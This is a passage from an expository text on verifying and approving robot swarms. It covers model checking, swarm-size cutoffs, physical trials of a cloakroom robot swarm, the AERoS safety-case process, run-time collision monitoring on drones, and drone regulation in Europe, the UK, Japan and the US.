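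Antuña and colleagues also wrote their own model of the alpha algorithm, with an explicit rule for avoiding collisions. In this model, two robots moving in a fixed order on a 5 × 5 grid met the requirement, which they had failed in the model by Dixon and colleagues. Antuña and colleagues believe their version is closer to how the algorithm was meant to work, but say the difference needs more investigation. They also left out simultaneous movement, which Dixon and colleagues preferred, because it lets two neighbouring robots swap squares, and real robots cannot do that.

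So two careful teams modelled the same short list of rules and got opposite answers. A proof covers a model, and someone still has to decide whether the model represents the robots. Some "true" results are also uninformative. In the new model, three robots met the requirement on 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 grids, but these grids wrap around and are so small that every square is next to every other, so the robots cannot lose contact if the radio reaches one square.

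### Proofs for every swarm size

An operator may not know how many robots will be working, since some may fail and others may join. Checking swarms of 3, 4 and 5 robots would not show how 50 would behave. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) presents a way to check all swarm sizes at once.

Their abstract model follows one or a few robots exactly. For all the others, it records only which states at least one of them occupies. If a robot can search, carry or avoid, the others are in one of just seven combinations, whether there are five of them or five thousand. The procedure then runs as follows:

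1. Check the requirement on the abstract model. If it holds there, it holds for every swarm size, because the abstract model includes everything that a swarm of any size could do.
2. If it fails, the failure may be one that no swarm could actually show, because the abstract model also allows some impossible behaviour. Look for a swarm size at which actual robots can reproduce everything that matters in the abstract model.
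3. That size is called a cutoff. All swarms at or above it give the same answer, so checking each size up to the cutoff settles the question for every size.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid and found a cutoff of three robots. A swarm of three fails the connectedness requirement, so every larger swarm on that grid fails it too. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes, and checking three robots took 15 seconds. Without the cutoff, checking larger swarms soon takes too long. They report that the number of states grows from 423 for one robot to 177,243 for three and about 2.8 × 10³⁴ for five. Their program stores states in compressed form and could still check five robots, but it ran out of time with seven.

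No number of trials could support a statement this strong, but the proof shows only that the algorithm can fail, not how often a large swarm would lose a robot. The search for a cutoff may also never end, because some swarms have none.

In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio define an emergence threshold as a swarm size at or above which a given property always holds, whether or not it holds in smaller swarms. Unlike a cutoff, which applies to every requirement of a certain form, an emergence threshold applies to a single requirement. Because this question is narrower, their procedure always either finds a threshold or determines that none exists, though the threshold it finds may be larger than necessary. They demonstrated the procedure on the beta algorithm.

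The definition suits cases like the beacon-seeking swarm, which needs at least five robots to make progress, but not properties that larger groups lose. In the foraging example from the section on crowding, four to ten robots could meet a target of six pucks a minute but 20 could not, so that target has no emergence threshold.

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, by Lomuscio and Pirovano, presents a similar method for swarms whose robots act partly at random. They show that no procedure can settle every such case when the number of robots is unknown, so their method sometimes gives no answer.

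### What the proofs leave out

The size results rest on strong assumptions. The robots are identical, run in step and move in a finite arena with wrap-around edges. In the alpha study they also have no collision avoidance, and any number of them can share a square. The grid stays at 5 × 5 however many robots there are, so "every larger swarm" includes a thousand robots in 25 squares. Real robots would jam long before reaching that number, but the proof does not account for this because its robots take up no space.

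The model's largest omission is physical motion. Its robots move exactly one square, turn exactly 180 degrees and lose radio contact at a sharp boundary. The stray robot in the failing path stays behind because all three drive at exactly the same speed and in the same direction. Real robots would drift, and the stray might find the others again or end up further away. Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, point out that most formal work on swarms abstracts away this kind of continuous motion, although an unforeseen group behaviour may depend on it.

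One type of model combines program steps with quantities that change continuously. It has been tried on a swarm whose robots synchronise their flashes. Each robot has a clock that rises steadily from 0 to 1. At 1 the robot flashes and resets its clock to 0. Every other robot then multiplies its own clock by 1.3, or resets it if that would take it to 1 or beyond. Suppose two robots start at 0 and 0.5. The second flashes after 0.5 units of time, which moves the first robot's clock from 0.5 to 0.65. The first flashes 0.35 units later and moves the second robot's clock from 0.35 to 0.455. Repeating the calculation shows that both clocks reset together at the ninth flash and stay together afterwards.

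When Schupp and colleagues gave every clock an exact starting value, they proved that up to 280 robots synchronise, using less than four minutes of computing. But the rule has no randomness, so a proof from exact starting values covers hardly more than one simulated run. When they let each starting value vary by 0.01, the program could handle two robots but not three within its one-minute limit. Small differences in the starting values let the robots flash in different orders, and the program has to follow each order separately. The robots also stayed still, and each saw every flash. Adding motion, obstacles and limited sight would make the calculation harder.

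### Robots in a cloakroom

No single method both covers every case and includes real physics, so Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) at the University of Bristol combined several in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*. They studied a small part of the job of a swarm that might run the cloakroom at a public event. Five round robots, each 25 centimetres wide, had to find three platforms called carriers in an arena 3.7 metres square. Each robot wandered at random until it found a carrier, drove underneath and lifted it, then wandered again until it reached a strip along one wall where it could set the carrier down.

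The requirements came from AERoS, a process for assuring the safety of emergent swarm behaviour. There were two of them:

- **Fire exit.** No robot may ever enter a red zone of 85 by 185 centimetres in front of the exit. At most one robot at a time may enter the amber zone, a margin half a metre wide around it.
- **Density.** Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery strip at any time. A robot counts as stationary if it has not moved for more than 10 seconds.

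In a swarm of five, 10% is half a robot, so a single stationary robot breaks the density requirement.

The team tested the swarm at three levels of realism, each in 200-second runs. The simple simulator treated carriers as plain circles, assumed that robots recognised objects perfectly and removed carriers once delivered. The detailed simulator included friction, gravity and sensor noise, left delivered carriers in place, and ran the same code as the real robots. In the physical trials, overhead cameras recorded each robot's position, so errors in the robots' own sensors could not distort the measurements.

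| | Simple simulation | Detailed simulation | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| A robot in the red zone | 14 of 200 sampled moments | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | Shown only as a graph | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| One robot in the amber zone | Shown only as a graph | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

After simulation and before physical trials, Abeywickrama and colleagues turned the data from both simulators into models for PRISM and wrote roughly 55 properties to check. One of them, in effect G(not red), means that no robot is ever in the red zone. PRISM returned a path that violated it at the 11th time step. The team used other properties to calculate probabilities, such as the chance that a robot enters the red zone within a given time.

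Model checking usually explores behaviour that nobody has observed. Here, though, the team built the PRISM model from averages over simulated runs, so checking it probably could not have revealed a failure that no simulation contained. This step seems more like a precise way to query the simulation data than independent evidence about the swarm.

PRISM also showed that the robots in the simple simulation spent more time avoiding one another than working, which is the interference described in the section on crowding. Searching, picking up and dropping off each had a matching avoidance state. Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that the interference could lead to livelock, in which robots stay active without getting anything done, and plan to add random time limits to the avoidance states. The simple simulation also did not meet the density requirement. The physical trials tested neither result,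 because they gathered evidence only on the fire exit.

### What agreement between methods is worth

The robots broke the fire-exit rule in both simulations and the physical trials, so the violation is very unlikely to be a quirk of one simulator. Abeywickrama and colleagues value such evidence because it helps a developer justify paying for a redesign. They suggest a radio beacon at the exit and a rule that keeps robots away from it.

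But the methods agreed on an easy question. The robots' program contained nothing about the exit, and the coloured tape on the floor had no effect on them. The red zone covers about 11.5% of the arena. If five robots were at independent random positions, at least one would be in the zone about 46% of the time, or 91 seconds out of 200. The real figure was 73 seconds, not far below that, and the robots started on the opposite side of the room. A single wandering robot would also break the fire-exit rule, so the violation does not depend on interaction, although the study presents the rule as a requirement on emergent behaviour. The avoidance and density results do depend on interaction, but they rest on one simulator.

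The methods also gave different durations. Physical robots spent about 1.6 times as long in the red zone as the detailed simulation predicted, and the time with several robots in the amber zone was four times as long. Five physical trials are too few to measure such ratios well. The cameras also lost sight of robots at times, for example underneath carriers, and the longest gap between two readings of one robot was nearly 23 seconds. Even so, with a limit of 60 seconds, the swarm would have passed in simulation but failed in the physical trials.

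Agreement between the methods would be weaker evidence if they had all found the swarm safe. One violation refutes a rule that says "never", but a lack of violations proves little. If five independent trials had all gone well, a true failure rate as high as 45% per trial would still have been compatible with the result at 95% confidence. A thousand simulations without a failure would lower that limit to 0.3%, but only for the simulated swarm. The levels also share the same arena, starting area and basic controller design, so a mistake in any of these would affect them all.

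The verification also led the designers to add a missing state to the simple simulation. At first, robots went straight from picking up a carrier to searching, with no separate state for dropping it off.

### Checking while the swarm flies

Engineers can add a monitor that intervenes when something is about to go wrong, instead of proving in advance that nothing can. Farrell and colleagues note that this reduces the work, because engineers need to verify only the monitor, not the whole controller.

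Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, put such a monitor on eight small outdoor drones. Every half second, each drone does the following:

1. It calculates a box that contains every position it could reach in the next four seconds, given its current speed and the possible errors in its measurements.
2. It broadcasts the box to the other drones.
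3. It compares its own box with each one it receives. If two boxes overlap, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

Two drones flying towards each other at 5 metres per second will each cover 20 metres in four seconds. Their boxes therefore begin to overlap when the drones are about 40 metres apart, or slightly more with each box's 1.5-metre margin for satellite positioning errors. The check uses no central computer.

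To test it, the team interrupted a normal flight by ordering all the drones to the same point at the same height. The monitor detected all 140 of these conflicts, on average 3.2 seconds before the drones would have collided. This is strong evidence that the method works in wind and with ordinary hardware. The true miss rate would probably be below about 2% if the conflicts were independent, but at least some of them probably happened together, because the paper also gives 140 as its total number of drone flights, including six flights of all eight drones.

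Tests like this are rare. Phillips and colleagues reviewed 330 recent conference papers on the control, verification or task management of swarms. Only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and 1% included one with more than three drones.

### How late a warning can be

The main limit turned out to be the radio. Calculating the box took about 5 milliseconds, and by computing time alone the method could handle 3,968 drones. But a broadcast took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on average, and only about 60% of messages arrived. Phillips and colleagues reasoned that if a drone sends five messages in a row, the chance that at least one arrives is

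1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

They therefore recommend choosing the look-ahead time and the sending interval so that five messages fit in before a collision. Their printed formula adds the broadcast delay to the four-second look-ahead, but the delay should be subtracted because it shortens the time available. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the corrected formula allows at most 0.875 seconds between messages. The drones' half-second interval is well within this limit.

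The worst delays are more worrying. In the second round of flights, the longest broadcast took almost 2.8 seconds. If every message were that late, only about three could arrive in time, and the chance of receiving at least one would fall to about 94%. The calculation also counts warnings that arrive at the moment of impact, too late to brake. It assumes that the radio loses messages independently, but a drone behind a building or in a burst of interference may lose several in a row.

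The guarantee therefore holds provided the positioning error stays within its margin, the drones move roughly as the simplified motion model predicts, and enough messages arrive. Phillips and colleagues suggest that future designs treat the controller, the checks and the radio network as one problem.

### Safe separation and useful group behaviour

A swarm can meet its collision requirement and still fail at its task. Eight drones that brake and hover will not collide, but they will not follow their target either. In temporal logic, they satisfy "always, no two drones touch" but violate "always eventually, the swarm makes progress". Foraging robots stuck in a jam fail in the same way, since each avoids collisions correctly but none delivers a puck.

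The two requirements can even conflict. The boxes cover the whole four seconds, so two drones flying one behind the other at 5 metres per second would have overlapping boxes if they were less than 20 metres apart, although they would never meet. The drones flew slowly in the test mission, which kept the boxes small. A fast, tightly packed flock would probably trigger the monitor all the time, and the repeated stops would break up the flock.

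A monitor of the group's behaviour cannot check a formula such as "always eventually connected", because no flight is long enough to show that a robot will never reconnect. An engineer can replace it with a deadline, such as "a robot that loses contact regains it within 30 seconds", and the monitor can detect any violation. If the deadline is too short, the monitor raises alarms during normal flight, and if it is too long, the robot may be out of range by the time anyone responds. To choose it well, engineers need to measure how long healthy swarms take to reconnect at the size and density at which they will work.

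## Safety cases and official approval for swarms

An engineer who has tested a swarm must still persuade others, such as an aviation regulator or a building's owner, that it is safe enough to use. For most machines, the maker does this by showing that the design meets a fixed list of requirements. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, obtains a type certificate for a design, and each aircraft it builds must then match that design.

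Assessing each machine separately works well for faults within a machine, such as a cracked wing, but badly for dangers that come from how machines affect one another. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in any hour. If they fail independently, one falls every 100 hours on average, and the chance that ten fall in the same hour is less than 1 in 10²⁶. But if a drone that loses power makes its neighbours swerve into one another, ten could fall together every 100 hours. Tests of single drones would produce the same failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour in both cases.

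Most standards for autonomous systems follow the V-model, in which engineers write requirements, turn them into a design, build it and test it before use. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) argue in *AERoS* that this sequence is unlikely to suit systems with emergent behaviour. One reason is probably that engineers cannot easily divide a group requirement among individual robots. For example, a requirement that 20 robots keep an exit clear cannot be split into 20 smaller requirements that each robot could meet alone. Two standards for ground robots, ISO 13482 for service robots and ISO 10218 for industrial robots, cover individual robots but not safety at the level of the swarm.

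### AERoS, stage by stage

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Researchers at the universities of Bristol and York developed AERoS, a process for building a safety case for a swarm, by adapting AMLAS, York's guidance for machine-learning components. AERoS has six stages, which engineers can repeat when they find a problem. In each stage, they fill in a standard argument diagram that links a safety claim to its evidence. Together, the completed diagrams form the safety case.

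The developers' example is the cloakroom swarm, which would store and return jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. One hazard is that robots block a path people need. This hazard passes through the stages as follows.

In the scoping stage, the engineers describe the building, the robots and the group behaviour they want. They include the sensors, the data that robots get from their neighbours over Bluetooth, and the settings a user can choose, such as the number of robots and their top speed. They then work out how one robot's failure could spread. For example, a robot with a dead motor might stop in a corridor, and others might queue behind it until the corridor is full. Abeywickrama and colleagues admit that the causes in a real chain of events can be hard to separate. This stage produces a list of safety requirements for the whole swarm.

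At the requirements stage, the engineers set numerical limits on the hazard. These include the 10% limit on stationary robots used in the cloakroom trials, and a rule that no robot outside the delivery area may stay still for more than 100 seconds. Other requirements cover faults. For example, if half the robots lose drive in half their wheels, the number of stationary robots must rise by less than 10%. A looser limit of 20% stationary appears to apply to the worst case. The evidence from this stage is a safety engineer's review and a three-dimensional simulation of a laboratory four metres square.

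These numbers do not fully measure the hazard, because they do not account for where the stationary robots are. In a swarm of 100, nine robots could block a doorway and stay within the 10% limit, as long as each moved slightly every 100 seconds. The later cloakroom trials added a rule about the fire exit, which solved this problem for that location only.

Some of the example limits are also impossible to check. Without faults, the swarm must have less than one high-impact collision a day, and this rate must rise by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. If collisions happen about once a day, telling such a small rise from chance would take roughly 8 million days of running with the fault and another 8 million without it.

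The data stage covers training data in AMLAS, but in AERoS it covers what the robots can sense and how the engineers will test them. The tests have to resemble the intended setting, include faults, and give each environment the same number of runs. For the blocked path, this would mean simulating narrow doorways with failing robots as often as open floors, so that easy runs do not dominate the results. The evidence is a report that justifies these choices, a list of measurements (such as the share of robots standing still), and a log of assumptions.

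*Model.* The engineers create the local rule by copying nature, writing it by hand or running a computer search. They record why the design should meet each requirement. For the blocked path, they might log a rule that makes a waiting robot leave a corridor after a few seconds. They also test how well the swarm does its job, for example by counting the jackets it delivers.

To verify the rule, the engineers check it against the safety requirements, choosing a method for each. Abeywickrama and colleagues recommend probabilistic model checking for the limit on stationary robots, because a model of the robots' activities can give the time they spend in each one. For motor faults they prefer simulation or physical trials, because a faulty wheel is hard to describe in a formal model. The engineers record in a log which requirements the swarm met, along with the evidence.

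During deployment, the engineers install the rule on the real robots, record where they expect behaviour to differ from the tests, and run trials in realistic conditions. The suggested first trial is in a storage area where the robots cannot hinder emergency services. Operators must also be able to shut down the whole swarm. This is a sensible precaution against collisions, but robots that stop in a doorway still block it, so the safe response there would be to move aside.

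Abeywickrama and colleagues describe only one published application, the cloakroom, and list a worked example of the entire process as future work. The five-robot trials in the previous section used two AERoS requirements and covered mainly verification. It is therefore unknown whether a regulator would accept a safety case built this way, or whether two teams following AERoS would reach the same verdict on the same swarm. AERoS also leaves out robots that learn. Its main value so far seems to be that it makes engineers state group-level requirements, which others can then criticise.

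### Europe's risk assessment for drone operations

Aviation regulators already have to decide how to handle many aircraft under one operator. For drone flights above low risk, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, generally relies on a risk assessment of the operation instead of a certificate for the aircraft. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), maintained by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024), dated 13 May, is version 2.5. EASA (2023) described the new version as fully compatible with the previous one, except that it lowers the requirement for containment, meaning measures that keep a drone inside its planned area.

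The operator first works out a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Measures such as flying only where buildings shelter people can lower this class. An air risk class reflects the chance of meeting manned aircraft. The two classes determine an assurance level from I to VI, and a higher level requires stronger evidence about the drone, the crew and the procedures. The operator assembles this evidence, some of it from the manufacturer, and the authority or a third party assesses it.

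The requirements follow from a target level of safety. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* explains that people and aircraft uninvolved in the operation should face no more risk than manned aviation already poses to them.

SORA suits swarms better than a type certificate does because it considers where and how the operator flies. But all the drones in a swarm are part of the operation, so a collision between two of them matters to SORA's safety target only if it endangers someone outside the operation. A collision that drops ten drones in an empty field may be acceptable, and so may a swarm that deadlocks. That is a reasonable limit for a safety regulator, but approval therefore does not show that the swarm works. The ground risk class also starts from the size and speed of one drone, so the operator would have to show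 separately that one failure will not bring down several drones.

No EU regulation seems to set separate safety requirements for swarms, but the subject appears in guidance. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), which contains the agency's SORA guidance, lists "multiple simultaneous operations" among its abbreviations. JARUS has a text on managing several simultaneous flights, according to a survey by the Japanese research agency NEDO (2025).

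The trade magazine article *Regulatory-Compliant Integration of Drone Swarms* in Drones refers swarm operators to PDRA-08, a risk assessment prepared in advance for a standard kind of operation. It reports that national authorities concentrate on compliance with SORA, remote identification, geofencing (software that keeps drones inside a boundary) and reliable communication. Reliable communication is the most closely related to emergence, but authorities also have to check how the drones respond to the messages they receive. In the Kilobot experiments on changing sites, a swarm with long-range communication adapted worse than one with short-range communication.

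The UK CAA has guidance specifically for swarms and defines swarming as operating more than one unmanned aircraft "controlled collectively rather than individually". The guidance applies to rotor drones that the operator keeps in sight, at one site or several. The definition depends on how people control the drones, not on whether the drones influence one another, so it seems to cover both a light show with fixed flight paths and a flock whose members react to their neighbours.

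Japan has also issued guidelines for operating multiple drones at once, including requirements for pilots, aircraft and operational management, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Japan creates new guidelines for the simultaneous operation of multiple UAS*. Under the guidelines, operators should define who does what and verify the operational risks and countermeasures.

### The American rule that has not arrived

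The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) currently bars a pilot from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver, as Tempest Droneworx notes in a report for the agency. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight (FAA, 2025). Congress had required a final rule within 16 months of the proposal, by 7 December 2026.

The FAA missed the congressional deadline for its Part 108 rule. According to Matt Ryan's *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026), the rule was still with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations, on the morning of 8 December, and had been there since 10 July. The limits below are therefore proposals, and the final rule may differ.

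The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule has two levels of approval. Smaller, lower-risk operations would need a permit, while larger or riskier ones would need a certificate, which brings closer oversight and requires a formal safety management system. *Matt Sloane Read the Entire FAA Part 108 NPRM* (Sloane, 2025) gives the permit limits as 100 active drones for package delivery, 25 for farming, surveying and several other uses, and one for recreation, but *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) gives the farming limit as ten.

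They also differ on how many drones one person may supervise. Nilsson cites §108.210(b), which bars a flight coordinator from having more aircraft than that person can safely handle. Sloane reads the proposal as requiring one person per drone, unless waived, until standards for larger numbers exist. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* finds both arrangements in the draft, depending on the type of operation. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says only that FAA will evaluate proposals to fly multiple drones case by case.

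The permit limits are based on how many drones a company flies, regardless of how close together they fly. A hundred delivery drones split evenly among 50 towns have 50 pairs that could meet, while 25 surveying drones over one field have 300 such pairs. The surveying operation could fit within a permit for 25 drones, although its drones have far more opportunity to affect one another.

"Cooperating aircraft" here means aircraft that make their position known electronically, not drones that work together. Under the proposal, drones would automatically detect and avoid cooperating aircraft and give way to manned aircraft that broadcast their position by ADS-B, a radio system common in aviation. In some areas, manned aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to drones. AOPA, an association of private pilots, objects and wants drones to be able to avoid any aircraft, whether or not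 it broadcasts. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between manned and unmanned aircraft.

The proposal relies on data services that compare planned flights before take-off, and on alerts when a drone departs from its plan, to keep drones apart. This works well for deliveries but badly for a flock, because each drone's path depends on what its neighbours do and nobody can file it in advance. An operator could presumably reserve one block of airspace for the whole flock, which would protect other aircraft but leave the operator responsible for interactions inside the block.

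Sloane reports that a flight coordinator could not fly a drone by hand, only give instructions such as a new heading or a return to base. This raises another difficulty in a flock with an alignment rule, because a new heading for one drone could also turn its neighbours, as a leader's change of heading would.

### How many drones can one person watch?

Much of the research behind such rules concerns the supervisor's workload. Researchers write "m:N" for m people in charge of N drones. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) describes a study that Oregon State University did with Wing, a drone delivery company. Pilots' workload stayed low to moderate and did not change much as the number of launch stations rose from 10 to 24, though they interacted with the system more often. Julie Adams, who presented the study, argued that the need to communicate affects workload and performance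 more than the number of drones does. Samantha Emerson of Aptima, the research company that organises the group's sessions, told DRONELIFE (2026) that the ideal ratio of operators to aircraft depends on more than the number of aircraft.

Ljungren and McLaughlin used a safety process to identify which functions drones must handle themselves, because manual control of a fleet quickly overwhelms people. AERoS, by comparison, includes an example requirement that a trained person monitor between 5 and 20 robots, so a swarm of 100 would need at least five people.

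These limits help less with emergence than with problems in individual drones, because a supervisor can be alert and have a light workload while the group approaches a threshold that no single drone's display shows. A person who can safely watch 20 delivery drones on separate routes might still be unable to predict what 20 flocking drones will do.

### When the group changes but every vehicle still passes

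Approval applies to a swarm as it was when tested, and swarms change often. The FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) says that type certification was not designed for drones, partly because manufacturers redesign them quickly and often. Three kinds of change can alter the group's behaviour while each vehicle still meets its own approval.

*A software update to one local rule.* The honking taxis are an example. Updating in stages adds another risk. If an operator updates 100 robots in batches of ten, the swarm passes through nine mixtures of old and new software, which separate tests of the two versions don't cover. Updating every robot while the swarm is out of service avoids this, unless a robot misses the update.

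The simulations of the Bordeaux drones suggest that if a company doubled its fleet without changing any code, the drones could lose the orderly flight the company had demonstrated to the regulator.

Mixing robots from two makers can cause failures that neither maker would find by testing only its own robots. Suppose maker A's robots turn right when they meet another robot head-on, and maker B's turn left. Two robots from the same maker pass each other, but an A and a B move towards the same side and block each other. In a swarm of 20, 10% of the possible pairs are mixed if one robot is a B, and 53% if ten are. An industry convention on which way to turn would solve this case, but makers would need to agree on a convention for every interaction that matters.

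It is also unclear who should test the mixture. Each maker knows its own robots but probably cannot see the other's code. Under SORA the operator applies for the authorisation, and the Part 108 proposal would make the operating company responsible for safety. The testing would therefore probably fall to the operator, who may know the least about either program.

### Re-testing, approved ranges and monitoring

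One answer is to test the group again after every change. AERoS supports this, because engineers can return to an earlier stage when a safety problem appears. The main objection is the time it takes. To show with 95% confidence that a swarm fails in fewer than 1% of runs, an engineer needs 299 runs without a failure. Covering five swarm sizes at four densities takes 5,980 runs. At 200 seconds each, the length of the cloakroom trials, these would take nearly 14 days of continuous running. A maker that released an update every month would spend almost half its time testing on physical robots. Simulation is much faster, but it can miss problems that appear only on physical robots.

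A regulator could instead approve a tested range, within which the operator could change the number of robots or the area without asking again. Existing rules contain parts of this idea. The British guidance for swarms ties applications to specific sites, the American proposal limits fleet size, and one AERoS requirement is that the swarm performs as required with up to about four objects per square metre, counting both boxes and robots. The range would have to limit size and density together, since 40 robots in a hall and 40 in a corridor interact differently.

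A hard upper limit on swarm size may not be enough. In the congestion model by Kuckling and colleagues, a jam persists after the robot that caused it leaves, so a swarm that briefly exceeded its approved limit could still be jammed after returning to it. The limit should be well below the congestion threshold, and the approval should include a procedure for clearing a jam before work resumes.

A range also does not cover a new interaction rule or robots from a new maker, since either can move every threshold inside it. After either change, the group needs a new test. Updates that leave the interaction rule unchanged should not be exempt, because even a faster motor changes how often robots meet and how much time they have to react.

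Monitoring swarms in service covers conditions that nobody tested. Abeywickrama and colleagues support extending assurance beyond design time so that certification can continue while a system runs. Monitoring also matters more when many swarms are in use. The 14-day test would have roughly a 72% chance of missing a failure that happens about once in 1,000 hours of operation, but fifty swarms working ten hours a day would encounter it about every two days.

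Under the FAA's proposal, operators would record each flight and report events such as unplanned landings, loss of control and damage above $500. Manufacturers would keep records of each drone's configuration, which could help investigators link a problem to a software version. But nearly all of this monitoring concerns single aircraft. If 25 drones hovered in a deadlock for ten minutes and then flew home, the operator might have nothing to report. A swarm operator would need to add group measurements, such as the share of drones standing still, the smallest distance between any two, and the time a separated drone takes to rejoin the group. Run-time collision checks and decentralised anomaly detection could supply some of these, but the safety case would then have to account for their error rates.

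Monitoring detects a failure only after the public has been exposed to it. It is therefore easier to justify for robots moving jackets in a closed storeroom than for drones over a town, where a regulator would reasonably want most of the safety evidence before the drones fly. The operator also needs a way to correct the behaviour of the whole group after an alarm. Reinstalling the old software restores each robot's rule, but the robots may still be jammed or split between two options, and someone may have to separate and restart them.
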